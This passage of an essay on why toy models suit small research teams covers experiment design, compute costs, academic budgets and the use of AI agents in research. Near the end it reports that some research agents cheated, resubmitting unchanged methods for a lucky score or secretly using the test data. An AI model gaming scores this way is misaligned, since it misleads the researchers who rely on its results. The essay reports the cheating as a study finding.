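Other names in the sequence can show whether digits change or mentions can be wrong. A name that has appeared with 4, 4, 7 and 7 is about 22 times as likely if digits change as if mentions can be wrong, because two identical errors in a row are rare. Adding it to the sequence raises the probability of 7 for the first name from 56% to 97%. A network that copies the latest digit would answer 7 with or without the extra name, so comparing the two cases distinguishes copying from using the other names as evidence. The comparison also confirms that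 the task contains enough information for a network to learn the behaviour.

The researchers could then start with a small transformer, perhaps with two layers. They would search widely for good hyperparameters, train it from 20 random seeds with the best configuration and record which strategy each run learned. As a control, they could train other networks only on sequences of the first kind. Those networks should ignore the other names, because there is nothing to infer from them.

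Suppose most runs use the other names, and one attention head seems to carry the information about which kind of sequence the network is reading. To test this, the researchers can take the head's output from a sequence in which digits change and insert it into one in which mentions can be wrong. If the head does carry that information, the answer should move from 4 towards 7. The same swap with randomly chosen heads should have little effect. If it has just as much effect, the researchers have shown that swapping outputs disturbs the network, but they haven't found the mechanism.

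Researchers should write down their prediction for a language model before they run the test. Here they might predict that the model gives the new door code a higher probability when other corrections in the prompt have held than when the prompt contains unrelated slips. They also need to choose in advance the prompts, the smallest difference that would count as support, and the result that would count against the prediction. Otherwise they could too easily find some prompt on which the prediction comes true.

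This test is best run on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, give three reasons. First, a company can change or withdraw a closed model. On one test of recognizing prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% from March to June 2023. Second, a closed product may contain hidden instructions, filters or tools, so its behaviour may not come from the language model. Third, it typically returns only text, while this prediction is about probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for showing that something is possible, but not for studying internal mechanisms, which may require the training data as well as the weights.

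The researchers should test models of several sizes, since a mechanism can matter less as models grow. If the effect appears, they can look for a head that plays the same role and repeat the swap. If it doesn't, they can replace the toy's digits with words, then its lists with sentences, retraining at each step until the effect disappears.

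## Why do toy models suit small teams?

A study like the one on door codes needs hundreds of training runs for hyperparameter search, repeated seeds and controls. A small team can do this many because each run is tiny.

### What a toy experiment costs

Take a transformer with two layers and internal vectors of width d = 64. Each layer has four attention matrices with d² weights each, for the queries, keys, values and output. Its MLP usually has two matrices with 4d² each. That makes 12d² weights per layer, or about 98,000 in the two layers. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per weight per token, 2 to make a prediction and 4 to work out how to change the weights. For a billion training tokens, the total is

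6 × 98,304 × 10⁹ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values adds up to 12dn FLOPs per token in each layer, where n is the length of the sequence. With n = 256, this comes to another 4 × 10¹⁴, so the whole run takes about 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

The calculation leaves out the matrix that turns the final vectors into predictions. This matrix is negligible for a ten-state Markov chain, but with a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would have 3.2 million weights, and the same run would take about 20 times as much compute. Artificial data therefore require less compute to train on, as well as being easier to analyse.

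Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, puts most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOPs. That figure is a hundred billion times the compute used in the toy run.

To convert FLOPs into time and money, we need the speed and price of a GPU, the type of chip that trains most neural networks. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives a peak speed of 310 trillion FLOPs per second for the A100, a common data-centre GPU. At that speed the toy run would take 3 seconds, but the network is too small to use the chip fully. If we assume 1% of peak speed, the run would take about 5 minutes. Garg and colleagues' 7-hour run suggests this assumption is reasonable, since it works out at about 2% of an A100's peak.

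Khandelwal and colleagues also report that reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that price, 300 toy runs would take 27 hours on one GPU and cost about $50. If the runs were ten times slower, they would take 11 days and cost $500. Repeating Garg and colleagues' larger run 300 times would cost about $3,900.

With 300 runs, a researcher can test five levels of task diversity in networks of three widths, with 20 seeds for each combination. Some of the budget has to go to tuning, and small models need more tuning than large ones. A single run of 10²⁶ FLOPs, by contrast, would cost about $330 million on the same hardware, even at half of peak speed. Newer chips would lower the price, but not enough for a laboratory to repeat the run 20 times to see whether the random seed matters.

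### What academic groups can afford

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped ones could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing. One professor at a liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs.

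The researchers then measured how long such equipment would need to train existing models from scratch. They timed a few training steps and extrapolated to the full run, using the fastest settings they could find. These are the results for the Pythia models:

| Parameters | Days on four RTX 3090s (gaming GPUs) | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s (newer data-centre GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
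| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

A group with four A100s can train a 1-billion-parameter model in under three weeks, which Khandelwal and colleagues present as good news for universities. But a controlled comparison would take longer. Training even the 160-million-parameter model with 20 seeds would occupy the four A100s for two months, and comparing two versions of the training data would take four months.

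Companies have moved further ahead. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The compute used to train such models was doubling about every five months.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that accepted papers on large general-purpose models used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Many papers don't state their resources, and when the researchers compared 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated.

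Papers that use more hardware tend to have more influence, but the association is not strong. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from three leading conferences on language processing. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of the total capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, venue and year, a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citations. These figures cover only papers that reported their hardware, reflect the size of the machine rather than how long it ran, and are not specific to toy models. Still, they suggest that research can get noticed without a large cluster.

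### A workshop with a compute limit

Some researchers treat a small budget as a condition of a good experiment. *Methods and Opportunities at Small Scale (MOSS)*, a 2025 workshop at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, invited work that produced insights with limited computing resources. The organizers encouraged authors to submit a notebook, a document that combines text and code, which a reviewer could run within about three hours on the free version of the online service Google Colab. The contributors included Daniels and Davis, whose task with interrupted series led to the translation test on OLMo.

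The second MOSS workshop, planned for October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models, set limits on scale. One track accepted work on models with up to 3 billion parameters, with a soft cap of 10²⁰ FLOPs per run. The other accepted work that anyone could reproduce in a free Colab notebook within 12 hours, using one GPU and 500 GB of storage.

The first track's cap of 10²⁰ FLOPs is generous for a toy model, since it would allow 100,000 runs of the two-layer transformer, but tight for a language model. A network with 3 billion parameters would reach it after about 5.6 billion tokens, whereas Allen-Zhu trained models of that size on a trillion. At half of peak speed, one A100 would reach the cap in about a week and four would reach it in two days, so the cap roughly matches what Khandelwal and colleagues' typical respondent could use.

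Requiring the whole experiment to fit in one notebook lets a sceptical reader change the seed or the data and see whether the result still holds. Readers can rarely check a claim about how a large model's training produced some behaviour, because repeating the training is too expensive.

### Borrowing someone else's large model

A small team that finds something in a toy model still needs to test it in a real one. It can do this without training a large model, because the developers of Pythia and OLMo published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training. Anyone can use these to study how an ability developed, as Yin and Steinhardt did with Pythia and Daniels and colleagues did with OLMo.

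Running a trained model takes only about 2 FLOPs per weight per token. Testing 100 prompts of 100 tokens each on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a seventh of the compute needed to train the two-layer toy. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 14 GB, which fits on an RTX 3090, a card that cost $1,300 in 2024. Finetuning needs more memory and time but is still common in universities, where 70–80% of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents used GPUs for tasks such as finetuning, running models and training small ones.

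Checkpoints can't replace toy models, because a team can't change how they were trained. In the OLMo run that Springer and colleagues examined, the learning rate and the amount of text changed together, whereas a toy experiment can vary one while holding the other fixed. The two work well together, since a team can find a cause in toy models, which are cheap to train, and then look for its effects in a model that someone else paid to train.

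### Do large laboratories leave toy models to others?

One argument is that incentives should leave this field largely to small teams. A company that trains large models can test an idea directly on the system it cares about, and it rewards staff for improving that system. An explanation of why in-context learning fades may interest the company but doesn't obviously improve a product. A university group can't run the direct test, so it gains most from experiments where it learns a lot from each run, and toy models are well suited to these.

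Several toy-model studies came from companies that could also test ideas on large models, which doesn't fit this argument well. Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues studied induction heads and superposition at Anthropic. Chan, Santoro and colleagues ran their image-labelling experiments at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Allen-Zhu developed the synthetic playground at Meta.

Large laboratories probably study toy models too because a large budget doesn't remove the need for controlled experiments. Olsson and colleagues had a model with 13 billion parameters but did not ablate its heads because of the computing required. No company can train a frontier model from 64 different seeds, as Gibson and colleagues did with their Markov chains. Large laboratories also employ people to understand their models, some for safety reasons, so improving the next product isn't their only goal.

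Small teams can compete on almost equal terms in toy model research. Xie, Garg and Raventós worked with colleagues at Stanford University on three of the most influential studies of in-context learning, and Reddy alone wrote the study that reduced an induction circuit to three numbers. None of them needed a large cluster, and having a thousand times as many GPUs would have given a company little advantage on the same problems.

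Small teams lose this equality when a toy result needs confirming at scale. Training one of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²² FLOPs. A group with four A100s would need about two and a half years for a single run like this, and Allen-Zhu reported 16 large runs. An open model may be enough to confirm a finding about what a network has learned, but if the finding is about how to train a network, a small team may have to publish the prediction and hope that someone with more hardware tests it.

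A method first tested on small models can later be used on large ones. NLP News' *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs* gives the example of DPO, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Its inventors tested it at relatively small scale, including on film reviews with a version of GPT-2. Because the code was public and worked with common software, others soon applied it to much larger models.

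Some research is also worth doing whether or not a large laboratory ever uses it. *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026) argues that a method that reliably helps at small scale already helps most researchers and practitioners, because they work at that scale. Raffel also cites research on the risks of AI, which can conflict with companies' interests. This conflict is a better reason for independent toy research than the claim that companies neglect it. If only the developers of large models study how those models go wrong, nobody else can check their conclusions.

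### Understanding a model and improving one

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the induction-head and grokking studies, has argued that toy language models, meaning small transformers trained on ordinary text, offer two benefits. Researchers may find circuits in them that recur in larger models, as induction heads do. They may also learn which concepts and tools help explain how a network works. Nanda is less sure of the second benefit, because some techniques that succeed in toy models work less well in larger ones. To help newcomers start, Nanda published 12 toy models with one to four layers.

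Yin and Steinhardt's ablations of induction heads showed that a circuit can recur in larger models but matter less in them. A small team that finds a familiar circuit in a large model knows where to look but still has to measure what the circuit does there. Nanda also recommends carefully testing how well lessons from toy models generalize.

The opposing advice, for people who want to improve a method such as a network's architecture, is to spend almost no time on toy tasks. According to this view, improvements on toy tasks often fail on real ones, and researchers may leave those failures out of their papers, so a toy success is weak evidence even when the experiment was sound. The view favours testing the idea on tasks as varied and complex as possible while keeping each experiment simple, for example by using an existing language model instead of training a new one.

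Raffel's own experience supports the warning. Five years earlier, Raffel and colleagues had reimplemented many proposed improvements to the transformer and found that most gave no benefit in the new code. The exceptions included mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token and are now widely used. Small implementation details can also decide whether a method helps, so the failures don't show that scale was the cause, but they do show that one successful test of an architecture proves little.

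Small tests can also miss good ideas. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture-of-experts layers might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOPs but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team working under the MOSS cap could easily mistake the smaller gain for noise and drop the idea.

The two pieces of advice mostly concern different questions. A positive result in a toy model is enough to show that some property of the data can cause a behaviour. For someone trying to improve language models, the same result is only a reason to run a larger test, though Canon layers show that this approach can succeed.

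### What AI agents change

A toy experiment that costs $50 in computing may still take days of someone's time. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (March 2026), Raffel describes giving a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash a short description of some experiments and a few pointers to documentation. The model wrote and debugged the scripts and started the runs in 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. Raffel estimates that this work would have taken a person a day or two. These figures cover only the setup, as the experiments were still running.

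This matters especially for toy models, because labour is such a large part of their cost. At $150 an hour, which is what one group at Anthropic pays its human researchers, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, or 24 times as much as the 300 runs. In research on frontier models, cheaper labour soon meets another limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

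(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives only 3.5 times the progress, because many ideas have to wait to be tested. The exponents are meant for a frontier company, and toy research probably depends less on compute. Four GPUs could finish about 25 of the 300-run studies in a week, more than most groups could design and interpret by themselves.

There is already evidence that agents can do useful research on fairly small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, proposed training methods, tested them and shared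 the results. Each test used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

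The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 methods, so some of it was luck. But the agents were inexpensive. Each cost about $4 an hour, so five working for the full 48 hours cost under $1,000. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, which is less than a day on four GPUs of the same type. These were H200s, which are faster than the GPUs most universities have.

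These were real language models with a score to improve, while a toy study usually has a harder goal. Agents are well suited to parts of such a study. When the best possible predictor is known, as in the regression and Markov-chain tasks, an agent can check a network against it exactly. It can also run every ablation that a person would find tedious. But no score measures whether the toy model captures the behaviour that prompted the study. An agent could produce an elegant circuit analysis of the letter-shifting task and still be wrong to call it a study of reasoning.

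*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge, so automated work could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even on easily scored work, Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others had secretly used the test data.

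An honest agent can also mislead a team by running too many experiments. Suppose it tests an idea on 20 toy tasks where the idea has no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of seeming to show one. The chance of at least one false success is 64%. A team that sees only the best result can't tell that this has happened, so the report needs to include the agent's failed attempts.

Raffel expects a flood of mediocre papers, since a student can now prompt a model through a whole project without doing much of the work. Agents could also help reviewers by rerunning a submission's experiments. Toy studies are the easiest to check this way, because an agent can repeat the training, try new seeds and change the data for a few dollars.

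Agents may also weaken one of small teams' advantages. Running many careful experiments quickly used to take skill and patience, and a good student could do it as well as a company. Now a company can assign a thousand agents to the same toy task. Small teams are better off doing work where more runs don't help much, such as noticing a strange, unexplained behaviour and finding the simplest task that still shows it.
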